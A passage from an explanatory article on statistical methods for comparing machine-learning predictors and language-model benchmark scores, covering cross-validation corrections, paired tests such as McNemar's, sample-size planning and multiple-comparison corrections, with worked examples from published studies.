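Instead of setting 1,000 prompts aside, the company might use ten-fold cross-validation. It would shuffle its log, split it into ten parts called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the other nine. It could then repeat this with five random seeds, each giving a different shuffle. For M1 this produces 25 × 10 × 5 = 1,250 scores, which a statistics package will accept as 1,250 observations.

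The 25 predictors don't replicate one another, because they are what the company wants to compare. With cross-validation, each predictor is a recipe that the company trains 50 times, so a comparison between two recipes has 50 paired differences. The data behind those differences overlap heavily. Within one round, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, or 89% of their prompts. Every prompt is also in the test data five times, once per round. If the log contains unusually many prompts that suit E2, all 50 differences will shift in E2's favour.

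To see the damage, suppose that each of J differences has variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

which never drops below ρσ², however many rounds the company runs. Meanwhile, correlated differences lie closer together than independent ones, so their sample variance S² comes out at (1 − ρ)σ² on average. An ordinary paired t-test uses S²/J, which ignores the correlation and makes the variance of the average too small. The right multiplier for S² is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

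The value of ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed approximating it by the fraction of the data held out for testing. With n₁ training items and n₂ test items in each split, this fraction is n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and the variance of the average becomes

S² × (1/J + n₂/n₁)

The result is the corrected resampled t-test. With 50 differences and ten folds, the ordinary multiplier is 1/50, or 0.02, and the corrected one is 1/50 + 1/9, or 0.131. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √(0.131/0.02), about 2.56. Extra rounds cannot bring the multiplier below 1/9, so the company's differences can never give a more precise estimate than nine independent ones would. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, the correction shrinks a t-statistic from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091.

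Nadeau and Bengio tested their method by comparing a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier that they had weakened until the two were equally good. They ran the comparison on 500 datasets of 300 items each, drawn from a collection of 20,000 images of letters. At the 10% level, the uncorrected test found a difference far more than 10% of the time, while the corrected test did so about 10% of the time. They also found that using more than 15 splits added little power.

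The correction is still an approximation. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every kind of data. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows that the plain paired t-test always understates the variance when fold scores are positively correlated. In the problems it studies, the correction tends to overstate it. So a difference that is still significant after the correction is fairly credible, and one that isn't may still be real. Where there are enough prompts, a separate test set is simpler, but it only compares finished predictors and doesn't measure how results vary with retraining.

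Some seeds change only the classifier's random starting point, not the folds. Those runs share all their data, so the company should average them before doing any test. Logistic regression, for example, normally reaches the same solution from any starting point, so five seeds would give the same score five times.

### How much do seeds and tuning matter?

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each of these sources of variation changed the score on five tasks, two with images, two with text and one in immunology. They varied one source at a time and retrained 200 times for each. Resampling the training and test data changed the score most. The random initial weights usually caused less than half as much variance. Tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate, caused about as much as the initial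 weights did. Together, these variations were about as large as the typical published improvement on the same benchmarks.

The common practice was to tune once, fix the data split, and average over several initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues showed that these runs are correlated because they share the same split and settings, so adding more runs eventually stops improving their average, as with overlapping folds. Even in the most favourable of the five tasks, averaging any number of them was only about as good as averaging two runs that varied everything. Randomising the data and the training procedure as well, while still tuning only once, raised this equivalent number to between 2 and 100, depending on the task. Computing 100 runs this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when retuning for every run.

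These were small neural networks, and the company's classifiers have fewer random parts, so the exact proportions probably don't carry over. But data sampling is likely to matter most for the company too. Bouthillier and colleagues found that its effect is largely explained by the limited size of the test set, which also affects simple classifiers.

### Tasks as the sample

A claim about embeddings in general needs evidence from many tasks. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks to test whether a language model could replace an embedding pipeline. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6, and the best embedding model, Octen-8B, averaged 77.2.

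They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap that resampled tasks. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew tasks at random with replacement from the 37 and recomputed the gap between the two models. The gap was 0.3 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to +3.1 and a p-value of 0.85. Because the tasks use five different metrics, resampling tasks also avoided having to combine items measured in different ways.

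The results were less even within categories. The embedding models led on the eight classification tasks by 5.6 points (interval 2.4 to 9.2), although this lead is probably somewhat inflated because it belongs to the best of 26 embedding models. Gemini led by 8.5 points (interval 0.2 to 16.8) on the six retrieval tasks, where a model must find the right document for a query.

Six tasks are very few for a bootstrap. Gemini's lead over Octen-8B on the retrieval tasks was −8.7, 3.5, 5, 9, 19 and 23 points. A paired t-test on these differences gives an interval from about −3.5 to +20.5 and a p-value of about 0.13, so the lead is no longer significant. The bootstrap interval is too narrow here because the method slightly underestimates the spread in small samples and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. El Assadi and colleagues note that the retrieval result is not significant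 after correction for testing five categories.

The 37 tasks are also not quite independent draws. For example, two of the clustering tasks use arXiv papers and two use medRxiv papers. El Assadi and colleagues chose retrieval tasks with small document collections so that everything would fit in a prompt. The result generalises to tasks of that sort, and they acknowledge that production-scale retrieval is different.

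### Matching the unit to the claim

An analyst should choose the unit by writing down the claim and asking what would be new the next time someone relied on it. The analyst should then average over anything smaller than that unit before testing, and treat as fixed whatever will stay the same. If several things would be new at once, the scarcest usually limits the precision, and adding more of the others helps very little.

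For the company, comparing E2 with C3 against E1 with C1, the rule gives:

| Claim | What would be new | Units the company has |
|---|---|---|
| The trained predictor for M1 is better on prompts from the existing templates | Prompts | 1,000 |
| The trained predictor for M1 is better on prompts from new templates | Templates | 50 |
| The recipe is better for M1 after retraining on a new log | Logs | 1, which cross-validation can only reuse |
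| The recipe is better for language models in general | Language models | 4 |

Four language models can't support much of a general claim. Even if E2 with C3 wins on all four, two equally good recipes with independent, even chances on each language model would produce a unanimous result, for one recipe or the other, 12.5% of the time. Getting below 5% would take six unanimous results, and even those would be weaker evidence than six independent results because the company's language models share their prompts. A t-test on the sizes of the four gaps could reach significance, but only if the gaps were very consistent. Without more language models, the company would do better to report the four results separately and claim only that the recipe worked for these four.

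## Testing two predictors on the same items

The company has the most data for its narrowest claim, that one trained predictor for M1 is better than another on new prompts like those in its log.

Suppose the company uses E1 with C1 for M1 and is thinking of switching to E4 with C2. Call the candidate A and the current predictor B. A is right on 720 of the 1,000 test prompts and B on 695, so A leads by 2.5 points. The company also knows how the two results line up, prompt by prompt:

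| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 70 |
| A wrong | 45 | 235 |

Someone who saw only the two accuracies, 72.0% and 69.5%, would have to treat them as coming from separate samples. Their standard errors are 1.42 and 1.46 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.42² + 1.46²), or 2.03 points. The 2.5-point gap is 1.23 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. A paired test on the four counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.02.

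### Where the extra precision comes from

For two scores on the same item,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when A and B tend to succeed on the same items. If a right prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, A's variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202 and B's is 0.695 × 0.305 = 0.212. The covariance is the share of prompts that both get right minus the share expected if their successes were unrelated, or 0.650 − 0.720 × 0.695 = 0.150. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances gives a variance of about 0.114 for the difference, instead of 0.414. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.07 points, about half the unpaired figure. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 4.6 points.

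Predictors tend to fail on the same items because some items are hard for all of them. This shared variation does not affect the difference between two predictors' scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an unpaired analysis has no covariance term, so it counts the variation between easy and hard items twice.

The benefit depends on how much the mistakes overlap. In each row below, A is right 720 times and B 695 times.

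| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 695 | 25 | 0 | 280 | less than 0.000001 |
| 650 | 70 | 45 | 235 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 220 | 195 | 85 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the two predictors' mistakes are unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. In the first row, B never beats A on any prompt. These cases would look the same in a table of accuracies.

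*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's own score. This is half the unpaired variance and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by about 8 in a paired one. Averaging several answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, because a language model often answers the same question differently on each attempt. The company's classifiers always give the same prediction for the same prompt, so averaging repeated predictions would not help them.

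Pairing helps less when models fail on different items. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on specialist examination questions in Spanish and English. In Spanish, the model Clef got 14 questions wrong, and another model, Jev, missed only 4 of those.

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, but this check has the same weakness as the unpaired test and is even stricter. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, scored models on 4,861 items that ask which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% (interval 95.0 to 96.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9% (94.3 to 95.5). The intervals overlap, yet the paired gap of 0.68 points has an interval of 0.08 to 1.28 and a p-value of 0.03, though it is not significant after correcting for the three comparisons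 among the top three models. The opposite case, separate intervals with no significant paired difference, can't happen when the scores are positively correlated, although Philippov and colleagues say it can. If two intervals don't touch, the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, and the paired standard error is smaller than that sum.

### McNemar's test for right-or-wrong scores

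A and B agree on 885 prompts, which contribute nothing to the gap. All the evidence comes from the 115 discordant items, where only one predictor is correct: A on 70 and B on 45. If the two predictors had the same population accuracy, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how unlikely a split at least as uneven as 70 to 45 would be in that case.

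The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities. In 115 fair tosses, a split at least this uneven happens 2.5% of the time, so p is 0.025. The approximate version, with b and c for the two discordant counts, uses

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 25²/115 = 5.43

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives 0.020. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. This "continuity correction" imitates the exact test and also gives 0.025 here.

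Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version of the test, usually recommended for small samples, should never be used because it is too cautious. In one of their examples, doctors tested 21 children for an airway problem before and after a transplant. Eight children changed status, seven of them for the worse. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the approximate one is 0.034. With eight discordant items, the exact p-value is 0.008 for a split of 8 to 0 and 0.070 for 7 to 1, so a test at the 5% level rejects only on 8 to 0, and its true false-positive rate is 0.8%.

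As a remedy, they prefer the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It is 0.039 for the children and 0.020 for the company. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the exact test produced false positives 2.0% of the time on average, when the target was 5%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The approximate test averaged 4.3% and sometimes exceeded 5%, but never 5.4%.

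With hundreds of discordant items, the choice between the approximate and exact tests matters only for borderline results. Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark that involves choosing the sensible ending to a passage, with discordant counts of 295 and 249. Kotawala reports a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one. These fall on either side of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify opposite conclusions.

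No version of McNemar's test has much power when there are very few discordant items. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six, and if there are only six, they must all point the same way. The rheumatology study warns that a significant result can then rest on a handful of questions. Paired tests can still find differences in small samples, however. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested six models on 30 court cases, recording whether each model's verdict flipped under a counterfactual swap. The models' separate confidence intervals overlapped heavily, but exact McNemar tests on the same cases found some significant differences, though one of the study's two main comparisons was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

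In a result much like the company's, *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) reports that CogSense-8B, a model that reasons about images, beat its strongest comparable baseline by 2.3 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.9 and an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0265. The interval and p-value fit together poorly, since an interval that narrow would normally go with a p-value near 0.005. The two discordant counts would resolve the discrepancy, and any paper that uses McNemar's test should print them.

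The company's p-value of 0.02 needs a correction for multiple comparisons if the company tested 24 rivals against B and picked A after seeing the scores, but not if it chose A beforehand.

### Tests for other kinds of score

The **paired t-test**, with the item as the unit, suits scores that are numbers instead of right-or-wrong marks, such as the squared errors that make up the Brier score. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses McNemar's test for words that the model either gets right or doesn't, and paired t-tests for translation measures that give each sentence a number.

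The t-test mainly needs the average difference between the two predictors' marks to be roughly normal. Williams argues against using it on right-or-wrong marks because each difference can only be 1, 0 or −1 and so can't come from a normal distribution, but the average can still be roughly normal. With 115 discordant items it is, and the t-test gives a p-value of 0.020, the same as the approximate McNemar test. With ten discordant items, McNemar's test is the safer choice.

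The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** uses the ranks of the differences instead of their values, so a few extreme differences affect it less than they affect a mean. On the six retrieval tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leads over Octen-8B are −8.7, 3.5, 5, 9, 19 and 23 points. Ignoring signs, the one loss is the third smallest difference, so the ranks of the losses sum to 3. If each sign were a coin toss, 5 of the 64 possible sign patterns would give a sum of 3 or less. Doubling for the two directions gives p of about 0.16, close to the t-test's 0.13.

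The Wilcoxon signed-rank test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their centre, and this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose A's probabilities are slightly better than B's on most prompts, but on a few A is confidently wrong and has a very large loss. The test could favour A even though B has the lower average loss, which is what the benchmark reports. On right-or-wrong marks, every non-zero difference has the same size, so the ranks add no information and the test reduces to McNemar's.

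**Paired bootstrap.** The company can resample its 1,000 prompts as El Assadi and colleagues resampled tasks, recomputing the gap between the two predictors each time. The middle 95% of these gaps runs from about 0.4 to 4.6 points. Each resample must use the same prompts for both predictors, because drawing them separately would bring back the unpaired standard error of 2.03.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, since a formula does the same job. The bootstrap is more useful for scores computed over the whole test set at once, such as average precision. It also adapts easily to complicated designs. The rheumatology study had each question in two languages, so its researchers resampled question identifiers and kept each question's results for both languages and all models together.

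**DeLong's test.** The AUROC also describes a whole test set, so it has no obvious per-item score to subtract. DeLong's test constructs one. For each prompt that M1 answered correctly, the score is the share of M1's wrongly answered prompts that the predictor ranked lower. For each prompt M1 got wrong, it is the share of correctly answered prompts that the predictor ranked higher. The average of the shares in either group is the AUROC. The analyst subtracts B's shares from A's, prompt by prompt, and computes the variance of the differences separately in the two groups.

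Suppose M1 got 670 prompts right and 330 wrong, and A's AUROC is 0.74 against B's 0.71. If the differences in shares have standard deviations of 0.20 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, the standard error is

√(0.20²/670 + 0.25²/330) = 0.016

The lead of 0.03 is 1.9 standard errors, so p is about 0.06. Three quarters of the variance comes from the 330 prompts M1 got wrong. When one outcome is rare, a comparison of AUROCs can be imprecise even with a large test set.

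| Score | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong on each item | McNemar, approximate or mid-p |
| A number for each item, many items | Paired t-test |
| A number for each item or dataset, with some extreme differences | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| AUROC | DeLong or paired bootstrap |
| Average precision and other whole-set scores | Paired bootstrap |

All of these tests need independent items. If the prompts come from templates, the analyst has to average within templates first or resample whole templates.

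### How many items a comparison needs

Kotawala worked backwards from the paired test to the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size:

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B)/gap²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For the company's gap of 2.5 points, N* is about 1,440 prompts. Testing A and B on different prompts would have required about 5,190 for each. On three real pairs of models, Kotawala repeatedly drew test sets of the size the formula gives and found a power of 80% to 83%, close to the intended 80%.

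Kotawala calls a gap "unresolved" when the benchmark has fewer than N* items. The company's gap is unresolved, even though p is 0.02. For a single comparison, a gap is resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, or equivalently if p is below about 0.005. Calling a gap unresolved is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it probably due to chance. The formula for N* is most useful before collecting data, with the smallest gap worth detecting in place of the observed one.

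Kotawala describes an easy mistake in planning a paired comparison. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the comparison needs 1,028 items (N*). A researcher with only a calculator for independent groups might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. According to Kotawala, a standard 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the pwr package for R all give 736, which leads to 515 items, about half of what the comparison needs. The Python library statsmodels gives 1,471, which leads to 1,030.

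The arithmetic is correct, because 736 items allow for the noise in one score and a difference contains the noise of two. But blaming the tools is questionable, since the standard two-group formula gives the right number for two independent groups with these accuracies, about 1,470 items each. The figure of 736 is right for comparing one model with a fixed, known accuracy, so the mistake is probably choosing the wrong calculation. Kotawala doesn't claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

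Kotawala also reports that the paired formula typically needs 2.15 times fewer items than an unpaired formula attributed to Miller. The reduction is real, but Miller's published formula already assumes pairing.

Kotawala used item-by-item results from five open models with seven or eight billion parameters on four tasks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Each task gives ten pairs of models, for forty comparisons in total.

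| Gap | Comparisons | Unresolved | Unresolved after correcting for 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here multiplies the required number of items by 2.11. In the closest pair, only Mistral-7B-Instruct was right on 121 items, and only Llama-3-8B was right on 120. Detecting a difference that small would take about 2.4 million items.

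The second set of comparisons covers the nine pairs of models at adjacent ranks in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. The last column accounts for clustering by the benchmark's 14 subjects.

| Ranks | Gap (points) | Discordant items | Exact p-value | Items needed | Items needed, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 253 to 111 | < 0.0001 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 284 to 76 | < 0.0001 | 778 | 778 |
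| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 32 to 20 | 0.13 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 1,871 to 1,076 | < 0.0001 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 1,680 to 1,454 | < 0.0001 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 1,449 to 1,439 | 0.87 | 2.7 million | over 10 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 352 to 242 | < 0.0001 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 787 to 684 | 0.008 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 1,227 to 1,200 | 0.60 | 314,370 | over 1 million |

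The gap between ranks 2 and 3 is about as large as the gap between ranks 5 and 6, but detecting it takes only about an eighth as many items because the models at ranks 2 and 3 disagree on far fewer items (360, compared with 3,134 for ranks 5 and 6).

Four of the nine gaps are unresolved without clustering. One of them, between ranks 8 and 9, is significant (p = 0.008) but falls short of the stricter standard. Correcting for nine comparisons leaves the count at four. Correcting for all 45 pairs among the ten models multiplies the number of items required by 2.14. Kotawala notes that the four gaps stay unresolved after this correction, but by the same numbers the gap between ranks 5 and 6 also becomes unresolved, because it would need about 12,400 items.

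Clustering by subject has a much larger effect and brings the count to the six mentioned earlier. The model at rank 4 leads the model at rank 5 by 6.6 points, a very large gap for a leaderboard, but the lead is concentrated in certain subjects, so the required number of items rises from 433 to 13,621. The lead is still about 2.6 standard errors, with p around 0.02 after allowing for there being only 14 subjects. Two other gaps lose significance, with the gap between ranks 5 and 6 at about 1.6 standard errors (p around 0.14) and the gap between ranks 8 and 9 at just under 2 (p around 0.07).

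Because there were only fourteen subjects, Kotawala resampled them, and five or six gaps were unresolved in 99.9% of the resamples. The count depends more on how clusters are defined. Splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, while grouping items by difficulty left all nine unresolved.

### How pairing gets lost

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluations, reanalysed nine models' accuracies on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The accuracies came from a table in the Llama 3 report that gives only one average per model, so Chandrahas had to generate right-or-wrong marks that matched each average and run an unpaired test. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over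 GPT-4o (0.8).

A paired test could easily have made all three gaps significant. Before correction, an unpaired test gives these gaps p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. If the models' marks had a correlation of 0.5, as Wang's rule of thumb suggests, a paired test would give p-values of about 0.001 to 0.002, small enough to remain significant after correction. Chandrahas therefore describes three as an upper bound on the number of non-significant gaps. That holds only if the questions are independent, and clustering by MMLU's 57 subjects could raise the number. Publishing the item-by-item marks would have let readers measure both the correlation and the effect of clustering.

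If one team tests predictor A on its own random 1,000 prompts and another tests predictor B on a different 1,000, the covariance between their scores is zero and the unpaired test is correct. If the sets overlap, only the shared items can be paired.

Kotawala also ran four commercial models on 3,000 MMLU-Pro items and removed every item on which any model's run returned an error, which left 1,350. The comparison on those items is properly paired, but they may differ from the removed ones, for example if long questions caused more errors.

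Philippov and colleagues handled missing answers differently. A safety filter stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering 297 of the 4,861 items, so they gave those items to Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 95.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.3% on the items it answered. Counting refusals as errors would have given about 89.5%, which is the relevant figure for a user who has no second model. Researchers should choose how to score refusals before they see which method favours the model they prefer.

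**A test for separate groups.** In *Enhancing missense variant classification in predicted intrinsically disordered regions*, Gnanaolivu and Hart (2026) tried to predict which missense variants cause disease in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Missense variants are single-letter changes in DNA that replace one amino acid in a protein. The study combined the embeddings of the normal and altered protein in four ways and tested each with four classifiers. All 16 combinations were scored by ten-fold cross-validation on 2,104 variants.

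Gnanaolivu and Hart compared the cells with the Kruskal-Wallis test, followed by Dunn's test for individual pairs. They compared existing tools with their own enhanced versions using the Mann-Whitney test. All three are rank tests for independent groups, and Gnanaolivu and Hart applied them to each method's scores on the ten folds. If every method used the same folds, which the paper doesn't state outright, the scores are paired and the tests don't account for the pairing.

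Ignoring the pairing can hide a consistent difference. Suppose B scores 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and so on up to 0.98 on ten folds, and A scores exactly 0.01 higher on every fold. The Mann-Whitney test compares the scores as two separate groups, which overlap heavily, and gives p of about 0.7. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ten paired differences, which all favor A, and gives p of about 0.002. However, this p-value is too small because the folds share training data.

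Ignoring the pairing therefore makes the variant study's p-values too large, while treating overlapping folds as independent makes them too small. The biggest improvements would surely hold up under a better analysis. For example, adding the new features to EVE, an existing tool, raised the mean area under its precision-recall curve from 0.506 to 0.792. The differences among the better cells of the grid are harder to judge.

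The study also lost the pairing in a second way, by scoring existing tools on all 2,104 variants but its final models on only the 421 held out from training. AlphaMissense's 0.733 on the full set therefore can't be compared directly with its enhanced version's 0.919 on the held-out set. Scoring both on the same 421 variants would fix this with almost no extra work.

### When a difference is large enough to matter

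With enough items, any true gap becomes statistically significant. If the company had 100,000 prompts and A and B disagreed at the same rate as now, a lead of a quarter of a point would give the same p-value of 0.02. A gain that small may not justify an afternoon of engineering work to switch predictors.

The company should therefore decide what gap would be worth acting on, preferably before it sees the results. Williams recommends a region of practical equivalence, a range of gaps around zero that are too small to matter. The right width depends on the application. A gap of one percentage point is a fifth of the errors at 95% accuracy, but only a twenty-fifth at 75%.

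Williams then uses a Bayesian analysis to get a probability distribution for the true gap. Probability above the region favours A, probability below it favours B, and probability inside it favours treating the two as equivalent. If any of the three probabilities reaches a threshold such as 95%, the analyst accepts the matching conclusion. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive.

Suppose the company sets the region at one point either way. With no strong prior opinion, its distribution for A's lead is roughly a bell curve centred on 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.07. About 92% of the distribution lies above the region, 8% inside it and almost none below it. The p-value of 0.02 is good evidence that A is better, but the company is only about 92% confident, not 95%, that the lead is large enough to matter.

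The region should be in points of accuracy, because Cohen's g, another common measure of effect size, can be nearly the same for very different accuracy gaps. Cohen's g is the winner's share of the discordant items minus one half. It is about 0.11 both for the company's 70 to 45 split and for the 32 to 20 split between ranks 3 and 4 on MMLU-Pro. Both effects are "small" by convention, but the accuracy gap is a tenth of a point on MMLU-Pro and 25 times that in the company's comparison.

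A non-significant result is also weak evidence that two predictors are equal, as the earlier power calculation showed. Gnanaolivu and Hart preferred averaging the two embeddings to multiplying them element by element, partly because they judged the two methods' performance equivalent. But they set no equivalence margin, and finding no difference in tests on ten folds is weak support for equivalence. Their choice was still reasonable, since they also found averaging easier to interpret.

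Philippov and colleagues found no significant differences among the top three models on the 307 hardest items, but they calculated that their test would probably have missed a true gap of up to about seven points.

Showing that two predictors are about equal takes more data than detecting a moderate difference between them. To show that A and B are within one point of each other, the company would need the whole 90% interval for the gap to fit between −1 and +1 points. If A and B were truly equal and disagreed on 11.5% of prompts, as they do now, the company would need about 9,800 prompts to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

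## Correcting a whole set of comparisons

If the company picked A (E4 with C2) from 24 rivals to B after seeing the scores, A's p-value of 0.02 must be corrected for the other 23 chances of getting a significant result. The simplest correction multiplies it by 24, which gives 0.48, far from significant.

### Declaring the family

The multiplier is the number of tests in the family of comparisons. A correction means little if the company can choose the family after seeing the results. It could decide that only two of the 24 comparisons mattered, and A would pass with a corrected p-value of 0.04. The company should therefore write the family down before anyone computes the scores. A sensible rule is to include every comparison it would have acted on or announced if the result had been significant.

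For a company that already uses one of the 25 predictors, the natural family is the 24 comparisons with that baseline. A researcher who wants to report which of the predictors differ from each other needs all 300 pairs. The company also has to decide whether the tests on its four language models form one family or four. Four families of 24 are reasonable if it will choose a predictor separately for each model. The family has 96 tests if a significant result on any one model would be enough for the company to announce a better recipe.

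The next table gives the lead A would need over B in each case, using the Bonferroni threshold (0.05 divided by the number of tests) and assuming that A and B still disagree on 115 of the 1,000 prompts.

| Family | Tests | Threshold for each p-value | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 2.1 points |
| All rivals against B, for M1 | 24 | 0.0021 | 3.3 points |
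| All rivals against B, for M1 to M4 | 96 | 0.00052 | 3.7 points |
| Every pair, for M1 | 300 | 0.00017 | 4.0 points |
| Every pair, for M1 to M4 | 1,200 | 0.000042 | 4.4 points |

The threshold falls by a factor of 1,200 from top to bottom, but the required lead only doubles, because the tails of a bell curve are thin. Detecting a true gap of 2.5 points with 80% power takes about 1,440 prompts for a single test and about 2,800 for a family of 24 tests.

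Leaderboard authors often test only neighbours in the ranking, which gives 24 tests for 25 predictors. But which predictors are neighbours depends on the scores, so nobody can list these tests in advance, and correcting for all 300 pairs is the safe choice. The results are also easy to misread, because first place may be significantly ahead of fifth even if no gap between neighbours in the top five is significant.

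Papers define families very differently. In *TabOmics* (2026), which presents a model for tables of molecular measurements, a family is the set of comparisons between one version of the model and the other models, on one metric and one set of tasks. Four versions and two metrics make eight families on the full set of 46 tasks. Each family has its own 5% error rate, so if no models truly differed, the chance of a false difference in at least one family could be as high as 40%.

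*URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) compares 62 combinations of document formats with one baseline, the single format that scored best, and corrects for all 62 tests on each metric. Beating the best single format is a stronger claim than beating an arbitrary one. But the best observed score is probably a little inflated by chance, which makes real improvements harder to detect and makes some combinations look worse than the baseline when they aren't.

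### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose that for M2 the company named five rivals to its current predictor in advance, and that the five tests gave p-values of 0.0004, 0.0068, 0.0125, 0.035 and 0.31. Without correction, four of these are significant. Three common corrections compare the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with different thresholds:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
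|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.0068 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.0125 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Differences declared | 2 | 3 | 4 |

**Bonferroni** uses a significance threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01 for every test. If all five true differences were zero, the expected number of false positives would be 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed that expected number. This holds however the tests depend on each other.

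**Holm** starts with Bonferroni's threshold for the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by 4, by 3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails. Here it stops at 0.035, which is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. Holm's method limits the family-wise error rate just as Bonferroni's does. If three of the five true differences are zero, for example, Holm's method can declare at most the two real differences before its first mistake, so the threshold for that mistake is at most 0.05/3. The probability that at least one of the three p-values for the zero differences falls below 0.05/3 is at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of zero differences. Since Holm always declares at least as many differences as Bonferroni, there is little reason to use Bonferroni, except that it's easier to turn into confidence intervals.

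*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 language models by the speed, energy use and memory use of the code they write. It also tests whether models that solve more problems write more efficient code, using four correlations that cover speed and energy use on two sets of problems. The p-values are 0.005, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.18, so three correlations are significant at the 0.05 level without correction. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, which gives 0.02, and the next by three, which gives 0.09. Only the correlation between correctness and low energy use on a set of ten compute-heavy programs remains significant.

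**Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false differences among those declared. With five tests and a threshold of t, chance alone should put at most 5 × t p-values below the threshold. At t = 0.035, that is 0.175 p-values. Four of the five p-values are within this threshold, so the estimated false share is 0.175/4, or 4.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.31 would include the fifth test and increase the estimate to 31%. The method declares the largest set of differences with an estimate of 5% or less.

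Benjamini-Hochberg can declare a difference whose p-value is above its own threshold, because the procedure selects the largest set that qualifies. With p-values of 0.0004, 0.022, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.31, it declares four differences, although the second p-value, 0.022, is above its threshold of 0.02. Holm would declare only one.

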